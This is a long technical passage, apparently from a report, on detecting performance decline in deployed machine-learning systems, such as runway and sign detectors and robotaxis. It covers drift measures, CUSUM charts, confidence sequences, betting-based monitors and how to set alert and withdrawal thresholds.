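Suppose the judge marks 65% of the unreviewed conversations as risky. Among 100 conversations that people also reviewed, the judge marks 66 as risky and the people mark 53. The judge's rate is 13 points too high, so subtracting 13 from 65 gives an estimate that 52% are risky. A refined version weights the judge by how closely its labels follow the human ones. If the two sets of labels are unrelated, the weight falls towards zero and the estimate relies on the human labels alone.

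Merad and colleagues combined human and automatic labels to estimate how many of 568 conversations between users and AI assistants were risky. Experts had labelled 52.5% of the conversations risky, while an AI judge labelled 65.5% risky. The team hid all but 100 of the human labels, estimated the rate from those and the judge's labels on the other 468 conversations, and repeated this 1,000 times with different selections. The combined estimates were as precise as estimates from 143 to 157 human labels would have been, depending on how the team chose which human labels to keep. The 468 automatic labels therefore added only as much precision as about 50 more human labels, because the judge's labels correlated only moderately with the experts' (0.59). In a simulation with a correlation of 0.9, 500 human and 1,000 automatic labels together gave the same precision as about 1,100 human labels.

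The correction assumes that the reviewed cases are as recent as the ones it corrects. A team that reviewed 100 conversations in March can't use them to correct the judge in October, because users may have started asking about things that the judge gets wrong more often. Merad and colleagues say this assumption is the one most often violated in practice. As a rule of thumb, they recommend at least 50 fresh human labels in every batch.

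### The model's own confidence

Many models attach a confidence score to each answer. If the scores are well calibrated, their average estimates the model's accuracy. For example, 1,000 answers with an average confidence of 0.93 should include about 930 correct ones. This estimate can be calculated immediately, without knowing the right answers.

However, the scores come from the same model whose performance is in doubt. In neural networks, they usually come from softmax, a formula that rescales the outputs to add up to 1. Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions*, note that softmax was not designed to produce meaningful probabilities and often makes networks overconfident. Engineers can correct the scores with labelled data, but the correction may stop working once conditions change. A hospital that estimated the accuracy of Kopanitsa's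 System A from its predicted risks would have been using figures that were themselves becoming less reliable.

Some methods estimate uncertainty better. One is to run the network several times with random parts switched off and see how much the answers vary. Ferreira and colleagues conclude that the provably accurate methods are too slow for real-time use, and that the approximations are still either too slow or not reliable enough for safety-critical systems.

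Monitors that read a network's internal values can have the same weakness. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning*, Dario, Chenevier and colleagues (2026) tested one on a network that finds the runway in images from a landing aircraft. Under the heaviest artificial noise, the network was wrong on 81.6% of images, and the monitor flagged only about one in 17 of those errors. A much simpler monitor, which checked four properties of each image such as brightness and saturation, flagged all of those errors.

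### How far the inputs have moved

A check on the inputs needs neither labels nor access to the model. A well-known example is SafeML, which Aslansefat, Sorokos and colleagues (2020) introduced for classifiers. It calculates how much a batch of recent inputs differs from reference data taken from training.

For a feature such as image brightness, SafeML works out what share of the reference images lies at or below each possible value. This gives a curve that climbs from 0 to 1, called the empirical cumulative distribution function. The recent images give another curve, and SafeML offers several measures of the distance between the two:

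- The Kolmogorov-Smirnov distance is the largest vertical gap between the curves. If half of the reference images have a brightness of 100 or less, but 80% of tonight's images do, the distance is at least 0.3.
- The Wasserstein distance is the area between the curves.
- The Cramér-von Mises distance adds up the squared gaps, so it takes account of the whole curve.
- The Anderson-Darling distance does the same but gives more weight to very low and very high values.

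Aslansefat and colleagues reported a meaningful correlation between such distances and the classifier's decisions, but a correlation doesn't determine how large a distance is too large. In *Keep your Distance*, Farhad, Sorokos and colleagues (2022) note that earlier work left users to find both the cut-off and the batch size. They calculated that their example, a classifier for driving-simulator data, needed at least 91 samples per batch, and they used 120, or four seconds of driving. They started the cut-off at the distance between the training data and the test cases that the classifier got wrong, then raised it in steps of a tenth of a standard deviation and counted true and false alarms.

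This at least ties the cut-off to errors. For most of the distance measures, they found a workable cut-off for moderate driving, but the balance of true and false alarms was much worse for dangerous driving. The test was also easy, because a true alarm meant a batch in which all 120 answers were wrong and a false alarm meant one in which 80% were right. It doesn't cover a fall from 95% to 60%, which an operator would most want to know about.

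Later work has not settled how to set the threshold. *Incorporating Failure of Machine Learning in Dynamic Probabilistic Safety Assurance* (Arshadizadeh, Asgari and colleagues, 2025) uses SafeML to check traffic-sign images for a convoy of automated vehicles. The method flags an image if the distance SafeML measures in any of the three colour channels is so large that it would arise by chance at most 1% of the time. This cut-off limits false flags to about 3% of ordinary images, but it has no connection to how many signs the classifier misreads. *Q-SafeML* (2025), which extends SafeML to quantum machine learning, still lists threshold tuning as a challenge.

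Even a perfect cut-off would not detect concept drift. If doctors revise the criteria for diabetes, the distance stays near zero while the model's answers become wrong.

### Unusual inputs and wrong answers

Many monitors check each input separately and reject those that look unlike the training data, on the assumption that a network is reliable on familiar inputs and unreliable on unfamiliar ones. Guérin, Delmas and colleagues (2022) tested that assumption in *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need*. They mixed ordinary test images with unusual ones, and because they knew which were which, they could simulate a detector that never made a mistake. They did this for 54 combinations of image collection and network.

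The perfect detector still missed many of the networks' errors, because networks also make mistakes on ordinary images. When the unusual images showed new kinds of object, it missed more than 7% of the errors in most of the experiments. It did worse when the unusual images were altered versions of ordinary ones, and it also rejected many correct answers in those cases.

It is also unclear where "unusual" begins. In one example from Guérin and colleagues, a network classified 94% of the original images correctly. As they made the images brighter, its accuracy fell to 80%, then 55%, then 38%. It is impossible to tell from the images alone which of these steps is too far.

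The landing experiment by Dario and colleagues shows that such a monitor can contribute little in normal conditions. On ordinary images, the network was wrong 20.2% of the time by a strict standard. The simple monitor flagged 19.1% of the images, but only 21% of those were errors, so it did hardly better than flagging images at random. It did far better overall on corrupted images, though not for every kind of corruption. With a medium level of one kind of blur, it rejected every image and so caught every error, but with a medium level of another kind, it caught only about one error in six.

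An operator can therefore order an audit because of unusual inputs, but can't compare the number of such inputs with a performance limit. Guérin and colleagues suggest a definition that would relate unusual inputs more closely to performance. Under it, a set of images counts as unusual if the model's accuracy on it falls below a chosen threshold.

### Monitors trained to predict failure

Vardal, Hawkins and colleagues (2024), several of whom also helped to write AMLAS, built a monitor on much the same principle in *Learning Run-time Safety Monitors for Machine Learning components*. They started with 4,110 test images of speed-limit signs and a network that reads the signs with 98% accuracy. They added haze and blur at five levels each, including none, which gave 25 versions of each image, or 102,750 images in total.

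They then measured the network's accuracy on each version and sorted the versions into three bands:

| Accuracy on the set | Sets | What the car would do |
|---|---|---|
| 70% or more | 15 | Drive normally |
| 40% to 70% | 7 | Drive with a lower top speed |
| Below 40% | 3 | Stop, or hand over to a person |

Finally, they trained a second network to identify which band a single image came from. In service, this monitor would receive the same images as the sign reader and need no labels. It identified the right band for 92% of the test images, compared with 60% for always answering "drive normally".

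For their example, Vardal and colleagues assumed three modes of operation rather than deriving the bands from a hazard. Under their method, the bands should follow from a safety analysis of the whole vehicle. A limit of 70% would let a car drive normally while misreading three signs in ten, and nobody has shown that this is safe. Vardal and colleagues acknowledge that different bands could lead to more missed warnings or more false ones.

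The 92% figure is also optimistic as an estimate of performance in service. The test images came from the same 25 sets as the training images, with the same levels of haze and blur, and often showed the same sign. The result therefore provides little evidence about rain, glare or dirt on the lens. The band also describes accuracy across a whole set, so on a set with 75% accuracy, a perfect monitor would output "drive normally" for every image, including the quarter that the network misreads.

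Amoukou and colleagues train a second model to predict how large the main model's error will be on each case. The predictions can be inaccurate as long as they separate most of the cases with large errors from the rest. The second model flags a case when the predicted error is above a cut-off. Amoukou and colleagues use labelled data to choose the cut-off that catches the most large errors while keeping wrong flags to no more than about a fifth of all flags.

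In service, the method monitors the share of cases that the second model flags. Suppose 10% of the labelled cases are flagged, with 8% of all labelled cases flagged correctly because they have large errors and 2% flagged falsely. If the flagged share later rises to 16% and false flags still make up at most 2% of all cases, at least 14% of cases now have large errors. The alarm sounds when a test that stays valid under constant checking shows that the increase is too large to be chance.

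The researchers created over 7,000 artificial shifts in four datasets, for example by bringing back types of case they had removed from the training data. The method caught 83% of the harmful shifts, and 11% of its alarms were false. Monitoring the average predicted error instead caught 67%, and 41% of the alarms were false. They also trained income-prediction models on US census data from single states in 2014 and ran them on other states and later years. There the method caught only 48% of the harmful shifts, though just 2% of its alarms were false. An alarm is therefore good evidence that performance has declined, but because the method misses many harmful shifts, the absence of an alarm is only weak evidence that performance has held up.

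The guarantee against false alarms assumes that false flags don't become more common in service, and the operator can't check this without labels. The second model receives only the inputs, so if the right answers change while the inputs stay the same, it keeps predicting the old errors.

### When an average hides a dangerous subgroup

Errors are partly predictable because they cluster in particular kinds of case. That makes an overall average risky to rely on, even when every label is available. Suppose a robotaxi fleet meets 10,000 stopped school buses before a software update and another 10,000 after it, and the limit is a 1% miss rate. The figures are invented:

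| Conditions | Buses met | Missed before | Missed after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clear day | 9,000 | 45 (0.5%) | 27 (0.3%) |
| Rain at night | 900 | 9 (1%) | 9 (1%) |
| Fog at dawn | 100 | 2 (2%) | 12 (12%) |
| All | 10,000 | 56 (0.56%) | 48 (0.48%) |

The overall rate improves, so a threshold on it would not trigger an alert, even though in fog the cars now miss one bus in eight. The overall rate also depends on the weather. If the company expanded to a city where a tenth of the encounters happened in fog, the rate would be about 1.5%, above the limit, with no change to the software.

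Separate limits for each operating condition solve both problems. If the miss rate is below 1% in every condition, it is below 1% for any mixture of them. Engineers can also set a stricter limit where a miss is more dangerous, such as in fog, where a child is less likely to see the car coming.

The drawback is that each limit needs its own data. CUBICS, the method that Herd and colleagues use to keep a separate estimate for each combination of conditions, can use data from tests and from the field, including trials in which a component runs in the background without controlling the vehicle. When it is uncertain which conditions applied, CUBICS divides the evidence between the possible combinations. If there is an 80% probability that a failure happened in rain and a 20% probability that it happened in dry weather, it counts as 0.8 of a failure for rain and 0.2 for dry weather. In a simulation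 of 5,000 operating cycles with eight combinations of conditions, the estimates approached the true failure rates, and those for rare combinations stayed appropriately uncertain.

On real driving images, the estimates for rare conditions depended partly on the engineers' starting assumptions. For the few people pictured in fog at dawn or dusk, the estimated detection rate was 22% with a pessimistic assumption and 28% with an optimistic one. The assumption made no visible difference for the more than 4,000 people pictured on clear days. Wrong weather labels were a bigger problem. When Herd and colleagues moved some clear-day results into the fog category, the estimated detection rate in fog rose, so a faulty weather classifier could make a dangerous condition look safe.

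CUBICS requires labels showing whether each answer was right, so it worsens the label shortage. At 50 human labels per group, the 1,024 combinations of ten yes-or-no conditions would need 51,200 labels for every batch. The operator therefore has to choose a few conditions, and the hazard analysis is the best guide to which ones. Ferreira and colleagues suggest using it to identify the situations in which an error is dangerous, such as certain speeds and distances to other vehicles, but found no work that had done this for machine-learning monitors.

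## Placing the alarm: false alarms, missed declines and delay

An operator who receives labelled cases has to decide which measured value should raise an alarm. The performance limit and the system's normal performance both work badly as that value, though they look like natural choices. Suppose the runway network normally misses 10% of images, its limit is the 12.4% that Pai derived from the hazard, and the operator measures the miss rate on batches of 600 labelled images, the output of 25 flights.

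If the alarm is set at the 12.4% limit and a network's true miss rate has just reached it, the measured rate will fall below the limit about half the time, because chance moves the result by a percentage point or so from batch to batch. Even if the true rate has risen to 13.6%, where the risk is nearly twice the objective, one batch in five raises no alarm. An alarm at the limit also leaves no time to respond, since the safety claim is already false by then.

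With the alarm set at 10%, a healthy network triggers it in nearly half of all batches. Staff who keep investigating false alarms will soon stop taking the alarm seriously. The alarm therefore has to be set somewhere in between, and its position determines how the operator trades false alarms against missed declines.

### False alarms, power and run length

The false-alarm rate is the probability that a check raises an alarm when performance has not declined. Power is the probability that it raises one when performance has declined by a stated amount. If the operator sets the alarm at 11.2%, halfway between normal performance and the limit, a healthy network sets it off in about 15% of batches (the false-alarm rate) and a network at the limit in about 80% (the power).

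Larger batches improve both figures. With 2,400 images per batch, the false-alarm rate falls to just under 3% and the power rises to 96%. But a batch of that size takes 100 flights to collect, so a decline that starts just after one check can continue for 100 flights before the next.

Monitoring has no fixed end, so engineers often use the average run length instead, the average amount of use before an alarm. *Sequential Monitoring of a Bernoulli Sequence when the Pre-change Parameter is Unknown* (Ross, Tasoulis and Adams, 2012) distinguishes the average time between false alarms (ARL₀) from the average delay in detecting a real change (ARL₁). If every check has the same false-alarm probability α, ARL₀ is 1/α checks. The small batches would give a false alarm about every 160 flights and the large ones about every 3,600.

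### Why repeated checks inflate false alarms

A low false-alarm rate per check can still mean many false alarms over a year. If an operator tests fresh data every day at the usual 5% level, the probability of at least one false alarm in *n* days is 1 − 0.95^*n*, which is 64% after 20 days and nearly 100% after a year. Farran (2026), in *When Your Model Stops Working*, calls this a trap, because anyone who keeps repeating a test designed for a fixed sample will eventually get an alarm, even from a stable model.

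Rechecking a growing collection of data causes the same problem. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated this in *Tracking the risk of a deployed model and detecting harmful distribution shifts* (2022), using a conventional lower bound on an average, designed to be wrong 10% of the time. The bound was wrong about as often as intended when they checked each stream of data once, at a size chosen in advance. But when they recalculated it after each new observation, the share of streams with at least one error soon exceeded 10%.

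The standard remedy is the Bonferroni correction, which divides the permitted error among the checks. An operator who permits a total error of 10% could assign 5% to the first check, 2.5% to the second, and so on. The tenth check then gets only about 0.01%, so even a serious decline may not produce enough evidence to trigger the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas found that under this scheme the bound did not tighten as data accumulated. Dividing the error more slowly worked better but still lost power, because successive checks share most of their data and the correction does not account for the overlap.

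### The CUSUM chart

The cumulative-sum chart, or CUSUM, adds up evidence case by case instead of in batches. E. S. Page introduced it in 1954. *SUrvival Control Chart EStimation Software in R* (2023) describes a version for yes-or-no outcomes. Hospitals can use it to check whether more patients are having bad outcomes than before.

The operator chooses the normal miss rate, *p*₀, and a raised miss rate that the chart should detect quickly, *p*₁. Each image then gets a score, *W*:

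- ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) if the network missed the sign
- ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)) if the network found it.

The chart keeps a running total that starts at zero and cannot fall below it:

*S*ₙ = max(0, *S*ₙ₋₁ + *W*ₙ).

The alarm sounds when *S*ₙ exceeds a control limit, *h*.

With *p*₀ = 0.10 and *p*₁ = 0.15, a miss adds 0.405 to the total and a detection subtracts 0.057, so about seven detections cancel one miss. A healthy network makes nine detections for every miss, which keeps the total near zero. At a miss rate of 0.15 there are fewer than six detections per miss, and the total climbs. Without the floor at zero, a long period of good performance would push the total far below zero, and a later decline would have to reverse that entire drop before the alarm could sound.

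A higher control limit means fewer false alarms but a longer delay. According to *Change Detection with the Kernel Cumulative Sum Algorithm* (2019), the average run length between false alarms is at least e^*h*. To get at least 10,000 images between false alarms, the operator therefore sets *h* to ln(10,000), or 9.21. *Sequential change-point detection* (2022) gives the average delay as approximately *h*/*D*, where *D* is the average amount by which the total climbs per image after the change:

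*D* = *p*₁ ln(*p*₁/*p*₀) + (1 − *p*₁) ln((1 − *p*₁)/(1 − *p*₀)).

This quantity, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how much evidence of the change an average image contains. The statistician Gary Lorden proved in 1971 that no other method has a substantially shorter worst-case delay when false alarms have to be very rare (*Beyond boundaries*, 2024).

The delay can be very short when each observation is informative. *Quickest Detection of Hallucination Onset* (2026) applies the theory to a language model that starts making things up partway through an answer. Each token (a word or piece of a word) provides about 3.5 units of evidence, so in theory one or two tokens could be enough to detect the change. For the runway network, *D* is only 0.012, because a single image hardly helps distinguish a miss rate of 10% from one of 15%.

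### How long a decline in the runway network would last

For a rise from 0.10 to 0.15, the average delay is 9.21/0.0122, or about 750 images. For a rise to the limit of 0.124, on a chart tuned to that rate, *D* is 0.0030 and the delay is about 3,100 images. Halving the rise therefore makes the delay about four times as long. Making false alarms ten times rarer adds only about 190 images to the shorter delay and 770 to the longer one.

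Each flight supplies 24 images, 12 for each of two signs, so the delays are about 31 and 128 flights, and false alarms are at least 417 flights apart on average. The 128-flight delay at a miss rate of 0.124 is tolerable if the rate stays there, because the risk then only equals the objective. A worse decline triggers the alarm sooner. At a miss rate of 0.20, where the risk is 20 times the objective, the chart tuned to 0.15 would signal after about 260 images, or 11 flights.

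These figures are cautious in that, by a standard approximation, the average number of images between false alarms at this control limit is closer to a million than to 10,000. If the operator lowered the limit until false alarms came every 10,000 images on average, the delays would shrink to about 310 and 840 images.

They are far too optimistic in another respect, because they treat the twelve images of a sign as independent. If fog hides both signs on a flight in every image, the chart records 24 misses in a row and its total rises by 9.7, so a single foggy flight sets off the alarm. The guaranteed run length no longer holds. A safer calculation counts each sign as one observation, for example by using one randomly chosen image of it:

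| What the chart counts | Delay, rise to 0.15 | Delay, rise to 0.124 | Average between false alarms, at least |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every image, *h* = 9.21 | 750 images (31 flights) | 3,100 images (128 flights) | 417 flights |
| One observation per sign, *h* = 9.21 | 750 signs (376 flights) | 3,100 signs (1,540 flights) | 5,000 flights |
| One observation per sign, *h* = 6.73 | 550 signs (275 flights) | 2,240 signs (1,120 flights) | 417 flights |

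The last row uses a lower control limit, so that false alarms are as frequent per flight as in the first row, but the delays are still almost nine times as long. The true delays are somewhere between those in these rows, depending on how similar the twelve images are.

One aircraft making three flights a day would take 17 months to complete 1,540 flights, while a fleet of 50 would take ten days. Pooling the fleet's data works well for a fault that every aircraft shares, such as a bad software release, but a dirty camera on one aircraft would hardly affect the pooled total. Only labelled images count towards these delays, so if reviewers label one flight in ten, every delay becomes ten times as long.

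The alternative is to check the objective of 2 × 10⁻⁴ failures per taxi operation directly. For 95% confidence, this would take about 15,000 operations without a failure, or 7,500 flights. A good network would fail this check more often than not. With a miss rate of 0.10 and independent misses, it would fail on only about one sign in 20,000, but it would have a 53% chance of at least one failure in 15,000 operations.

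A CUSUM on these failures would also be slow. At one false alarm per 417 flights, it would take over 26,000 flights to detect a rise from one failure in 20,000 to one in 5,000. Misses in individual images are common, so monitoring them is faster, but it relies on the binomial formula.

### When the normal rate is uncertain

A CUSUM also requires the normal miss rate, and Ross, Tasoulis and Adams warn that most such methods treat it as known exactly. Operators usually have only an estimate. If the network's true normal rate were 0.11 instead of the estimated 0.10, a chart tuned to give one false alarm per 10,000 images would give one about every 3,000.

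Ross and colleagues propose a method that doesn't require knowing the normal failure rate or the raised one. After each new case, it splits the record at every possible point and tests whether failures are more common after the split than before it. They set it up for an average of 500 observations between false alarms, and in simulations the actual average ranged from 500 to about 1,000, depending on the failure rate. It performed comparably to a CUSUM with the correct rates. However, the method compares the system only with its own past in service, so it will not detect a system that was already worse on its first day than its approval tests suggested.

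### Confidence sequences

Podkopaev and Ramdas use confidence sequences to compare performance in service with performance at approval, allowing for uncertainty in both. An ordinary 95% confidence interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value at one sample size chosen in advance. A 95% confidence sequence is a series of intervals, one for each sample size, with a 95% chance that all of them contain the true value. The operator can therefore check the results after every case and stop at any time without increasing the chance of error.

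The procedure has four steps:

1. Measure the error rate on a labelled sample at approval, and calculate an upper bound on the true rate. The bound has a small probability δ₁ of being too low.
2. Choose a tolerance, which is the increase in the error rate that the operator is willing to ignore.
3. As labelled cases arrive in service, use a confidence sequence to keep a lower bound on the average error rate so far. The probability that this bound is ever too high is at most δ₂.
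4. Raise the alarm when the lower bound from service exceeds the upper bound from approval plus the tolerance.

If the error rate never rises by more than the tolerance, the probability of ever raising an alarm is at most δ₁ + δ₂, however often the operator checks. The guarantee requires independent cases and a bounded measure of error (for example, 1 for a miss and 0 for a detection), but no assumption about how the inputs change.

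The tolerance keeps harmless changes from raising the alarm. Podkopaev and Ramdas trained a network on handwritten digits, set the alarm for a rise of 10 percentage points in the error rate, and then distorted the digits in several ways. Only shifting the digits sideways or up and down was consistently harmful, although to a person it looks like the mildest distortion. In a similar test with three levels of fog added to photographs, only the thickest fog consistently raised the error rate enough to count as harmful.

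The guarantee makes detection slower. *Sequential change detection via backward confidence sequences* (Shekhar and Ramdas, 2023) gives a formula for normally distributed data that, at 1,000 observations, produces an interval about twice as wide as an ordinary one. Suppose Pai's approval test put the runway network's miss rate at no more than 0.112, and the operator sets the tolerance to zero. Applied to the network's misses as an approximation, the formula implies that detecting a rise to 0.15 would take about 1,500 independent images, and detecting a rise to 0.124 would take about 13,400. With a tolerance of 0.012, the alarm line would be at 0.124, and the alarm would sound only after the network was clearly past its limit. Uncertainty at approval therefore leaves the operator with less of the margin needed in service.

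The delay also grows with the length of the good record before the decline, because the method averages over all cases so far. If the network had run at 0.10 for 10,000 images before rising to 0.15, the alarm would take about 8,000 further images instead of 1,500. One remedy is to start a new test at every case and raise the alarm as soon as any of the tests does. This replaces the limit on the chance of *ever* raising a false alarm with a minimum average run length.

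Shekhar and Ramdas argue that this trade-off is unavoidable, since fast detection requires tolerating an occasional false alarm. For an operator who expects to run a system for years, an alarm with a known average rate of false alarms seems the better choice. A false alarm every few thousand flights requires an investigation, but 8,000 more images of degraded performance could do much more harm.

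### Monitors that bet against the safety case's model

Much of the work from 2025 and 2026 uses a method of collecting evidence that resembles gambling. The monitor starts with one unit of imaginary money and repeatedly bets that the system no longer behaves as described. The odds are set so that, if the description is right, the money cannot grow on average and has at most a one in 20 chance of ever reaching 20 units. Setting the alarm at 20 units therefore limits the chance of ever raising a false alarm to at most 5%.

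*Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (Kurečka, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2026) uses such bets to check a model of how a system and its surroundings behave. A safety argument may rely on such a model being correct. In the paper's example, under the model, a robot's moves succeed between 65% and 85% of the time. A bet that multiplies the money by 1.1 after a success and by 0.4 after a failure loses slightly on average, even at 85%. If a tailwind raises the success rate to 95%, the money grows by about 4.5% per move and would reach 20 units after roughly 67 moves.

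The tests of the monitors covered 925 combinations of simulated system, model error and model type. The false-alarm rate stayed below 5% in every case where the model was right. The monitors raised no alarm in 5.0% of the runs in which an ideal monitor that knew the true probabilities did, compared with 15.8% and 21.5% for two earlier methods. Each run lasted 10,000 steps, so some model errors went undetected even over a long period.

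Farran uses betting to detect changes in calibration. For each prediction, the monitor records where the actual outcome fell within the predicted range. It compares each new position with all the earlier ones and bets that any new pattern will continue. Farran ran it on 10,000 simulated streams, each with 2,500 cases before a change and 2,500 after. The monitor raised a false alarm in 3.8% of the streams and detected the change in all the others. The average delay was 77 cases for an abrupt change, 189 for a gradual one, and 1,919 for one that began in a small part of the input range and spread.

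An older method called ADWIN was faster in all three situations, with delays of 27, 27 and 115 cases, and raised false alarms in only 0.9% of the streams. It has no guarantee for monitoring without an end date, but these results give an operator little reason to abandon it when monitoring a few thousand cases. Four other common detectors raised false alarms in about 90% or more of the streams at their default settings. Farran also notes that the new monitor raises an alarm when calibration improves, and that it may react too slowly to a change after a long stable period.

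### Models that adapt themselves

Some models keep adjusting their parameters to new, unlabelled inputs while in service, which is called test-time adaptation. This can maintain performance as conditions change, but it can also damage a model so badly that it gives every input the same answer. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (Schirmer, Jazbec and colleagues, 2025) extended Podkopaev and Ramdas's test to such models. The researchers used the model's uncertainty as a proxy for the missing labels, and recalculated the uncertainty cut-off on 1,000 labelled images as the model changed.

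On images with severe artificial noise, the alarm sounded in fewer than 25 steps for every adaptation method Schirmer and colleagues tested. It stayed silent on satellite images where the error rate rose steadily but remained within the tolerance of five percentage points. It also detected a model that had collapsed into giving the same answer every time. The alarm was allowed up to a 20% chance of ever sounding falsely, and a stricter limit would mean longer delays. Schirmer and colleagues concede that the delays may already be too long where a late alarm is much worse than a false one.

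This method, like the label-free method of Amoukou and colleagues, assumes that false flags don't become more common in service, though it allows an increase if the proxy also misses more errors. The assumption held in nearly all the tests, but not for the model without adaptation under severe noise.

### Alarms for changes that affect a decision

An alarm is useful only if somebody would act differently because of it. *Deciding When to Decide* (Zheng, Wiberg and Zhu, 2026) therefore tests whether a decision made under old conditions is still close to the best available. In one experiment, a shop divides its shelf space among clothing, footwear and accessories. When the kinds of clothing in demand changed but each group's share of demand did not, a general test for changed inputs raised an alarm in up to 100% of trials and the paper's method in at most 6%. When the shares changed in a way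 that hardly affected costs but made a different division of shelf space better, the paper's method raised an alarm in 68% of trials at the largest change reported, compared with 4% for a cost monitor modelled on Podkopaev and Ramdas.

Zheng and colleagues also applied the method to the police zones that Atlanta used from 2011 to 2019. A conventional monitor signalled a change at every check. The new method first raised an alarm in June 2016, nearly three years before the city replaced the zones. The alarm also came about a year before the rise in workload imbalance that Zhu and other colleagues had measured in an earlier study. This is one case examined in hindsight, and the alarm date depends on the chosen tolerance of 20%. The method's guarantees hold only for large samples, and Zheng and colleagues leave proper control of repeated checks to future work.

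A more basic drawback for a safety case is that the criterion can miss a breach of the performance limit. If fog makes every available sign detector unsafe, the current one may still be the best choice, and the criterion would then trigger no alarm. It can help an operator decide when retraining is worthwhile, but it cannot replace a limit derived from the hazard.

### Systems that decline and recover

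Most alarms are designed to sound once, after which someone stops the process and repairs it. A hospital that performs badly has to stay open while it improves, so its managers need to know whether performance is acceptable now. The method in *Sequential Bayesian Monitoring for Recoverable and Drifting Processes* (Ross, 2026) calculates the probability that it is after each observation, and signals when that probability falls below a threshold. In an example with batches of 500 items, the signal came 11 batches after the defect rate rose from 1% to 1.5% and cleared 15 batches after the rate returned to normal. A later rise to 2% took three batches to detect.

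In a larger simulation, Ross monitored the time between failures and set the threshold to give about one false signal per 200 observations. When failures became four times as frequent, the average delay was 6.6 observations, and the method detected the recovery after 4.6. When the failure rate rose gradually to the same level over 50 observations, the signal came about 23 observations after the increase began.

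The results depend on how the operator expects performance to decline. Ross set up the method to detect more frequent failures, and when failures became rarer instead, it missed the first change in 77% of runs. Missing an improvement is harmless here, but an operator who expected the wrong kind of decline could miss it in the same way. A short reference period is also dangerous, since with only five observations of normal service and a vague initial estimate of the failure rate, the method missed the first decline in 19% of runs.

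### Where the guarantees stop

The error guarantees of these monitors limit false alarms, but not how long a decline can last before the alarm sounds. The delays quoted here are averages for a particular size and kind of decline, and an individual delay can be much longer. An operator who needs a decline detected within 100 flights has to simulate the plausible declines identified in the hazard analysis and count how often the alarm sounds in time.

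A guarantee also covers only one monitor at a time. An operator might run five charts on the same flights to track missed signs, false detections, calibration and so on. If each chart averages 5,000 flights between false alarms, the five together will produce one about every 1,000 flights. Raising each control limit restores the original frequency, but every chart then takes longer to detect a real decline.

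Using a separate chart for each condition leaves the total number of false alarms about the same, because each sign goes to only one chart, but each chart fills more slowly and so takes longer to detect a decline. If one sign in a hundred appears in fog, a fog chart that needs 750 signs to detect a decline will take about 37,500 flights to collect them.

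## Choosing between an alert, degraded operation and withdrawal

An alarm comes early enough only if the operator can still reduce the risk before performance reaches its limit. Every threshold therefore has to meet a time condition:

detection delay + decision time + action time < time the decline takes to reach the performance limit.

Both sides of the condition are measured from the moment the true performance crosses the threshold. The response time is the time people take to choose a response (the decision time) plus the time they take to carry it out (the action time). The same condition applies within a single trip. Ferreira and colleagues describe a mobile robot that must not hit anyone. Its monitor compares the distance to the nearest obstacle with the robot's braking distance, so that the robot can brake while it still has room to stop.

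### Working back from the limit

The time condition explains the thresholds in the school-bus example, where the limit was 10 illegal passes per 10,000 stopped buses. Suppose again that the true rate rises by 0.5 a week and that the figures arrive two weeks late. A committee needs a week to decide on withdrawal, which the earlier calculation left out, and removing the vehicles from the roads takes another week. The rate rises by 2 over those four weeks, so the withdrawal threshold can be at most 10 − 2 = 8.

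The restriction threshold should be low enough that degraded operation may still make withdrawal unnecessary. Suppose the operator needs a week to decide on the restriction and a week to send it to the cars. Even if the restriction works at once, the reported rate keeps climbing for two more weeks, because the figures are two weeks old. The operator therefore has to start four weeks before the reported rate would reach 8, which puts the restriction threshold at 6.

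The alert threshold should likewise give engineers time to avoid the restriction. If they can find the fault and install a fix in two weeks, and the improvement takes another two weeks to show up in the figures, the alert threshold is 4. Two weeks is optimistic, since Waymo needed eight from the first known event to the last updated car. If the fix took eight weeks, the alert threshold would have to be 1, which is below the normal rate of about 2. The operator would then have to accept that a steady decline leads to a restriction before engineers can fix the fault.

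British guidance for fuel depots, *Safety and environmental standards for fuel storage sites*, uses the same arithmetic. In its example, a tank 20 metres high fills at up to 1,200 cubic metres an hour. An automatic trip needs two minutes to stop the flow, during which the level rises by 8 centimetres, so the trip is set at 19.92 metres. An alarm is set 20 centimetres lower, at 19.72 metres, to allow five minutes for the response.

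The tank can't fill faster than the pump allows, but nothing similar limits how fast an AI system's performance can decline. If the rate of illegal passes rose by 1 a week instead of 0.5, the same calculation would give thresholds of 6, 2 and −2. The safety case therefore has to state the fastest decline the thresholds can handle, and the operator needs some other protection against faster declines.

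### How nuclear plants set trip values

The calculation so far treats the reported rate as exact. The nuclear industry has a well-established method for inexact measurements. ISA, a standards body for automation, began reviewing the problem in 1975. ISA (2000) describes early plants where the trip value, or setpoint, equalled the permitted limit and left no margin for error. In others, the setpoint was so close to the end of an instrument's range that drift moved it outside the range, and the trip could no longer work.

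US regulations now require automatic protection to correct an abnormal situation before a nuclear plant exceeds a safety limit. To calculate the setpoint that triggers this protection, engineers start from the analytical limit, the value by which protective action must begin according to the safety analysis, and subtract the total measurement uncertainty. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's current guide is *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2021). An earlier draft, *Setpoints for Safety-Related Instrumentation* (2014), explains the calculation in more detail.

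Suppose the analytical limit is 100 units, the sensor can be wrong by 6 and the electronics by 3. The instrument also drifts by 1 unit every six months, and technicians recalibrate it once a year. The draft counts this as a drift of 2, because it does not assume that successive periods partly cancel out. If the three errors are independent and normally distributed, engineers combine them as

total uncertainty = √(6² + 3² + 2²) = 7,

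so the setpoint can be at most 93. They add any error that always acts in the same direction in full. They also have to allow for the time that valves and other equipment take to work, unless the safety analysis already includes it.

Each error figure must cover at least 95% of cases with 95% confidence. Only errors in one direction delay the trip, so the chance that measurement error delays it past the analytical limit is at most 2.5%.

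To apply this standard to the robotaxis, the operator needs a threshold that a fleet with a true rate of 8 would reach in at least 97.5% of reports. If each report covers 100,000 stopped buses, the withdrawal threshold falls from 8 to about 6. If each report covers only 10,000, the threshold falls to 3, and a healthy fleet with a rate of 2 would reach it in about a third of reports.

The NRC draft advises plants with too many unnecessary trips to consider better instruments or more frequent calibration, and strongly discourages reducing the margin. A robotaxi company could count more buses per report, but if that means waiting longer for each report, detection takes longer and the company has to lower the threshold again.

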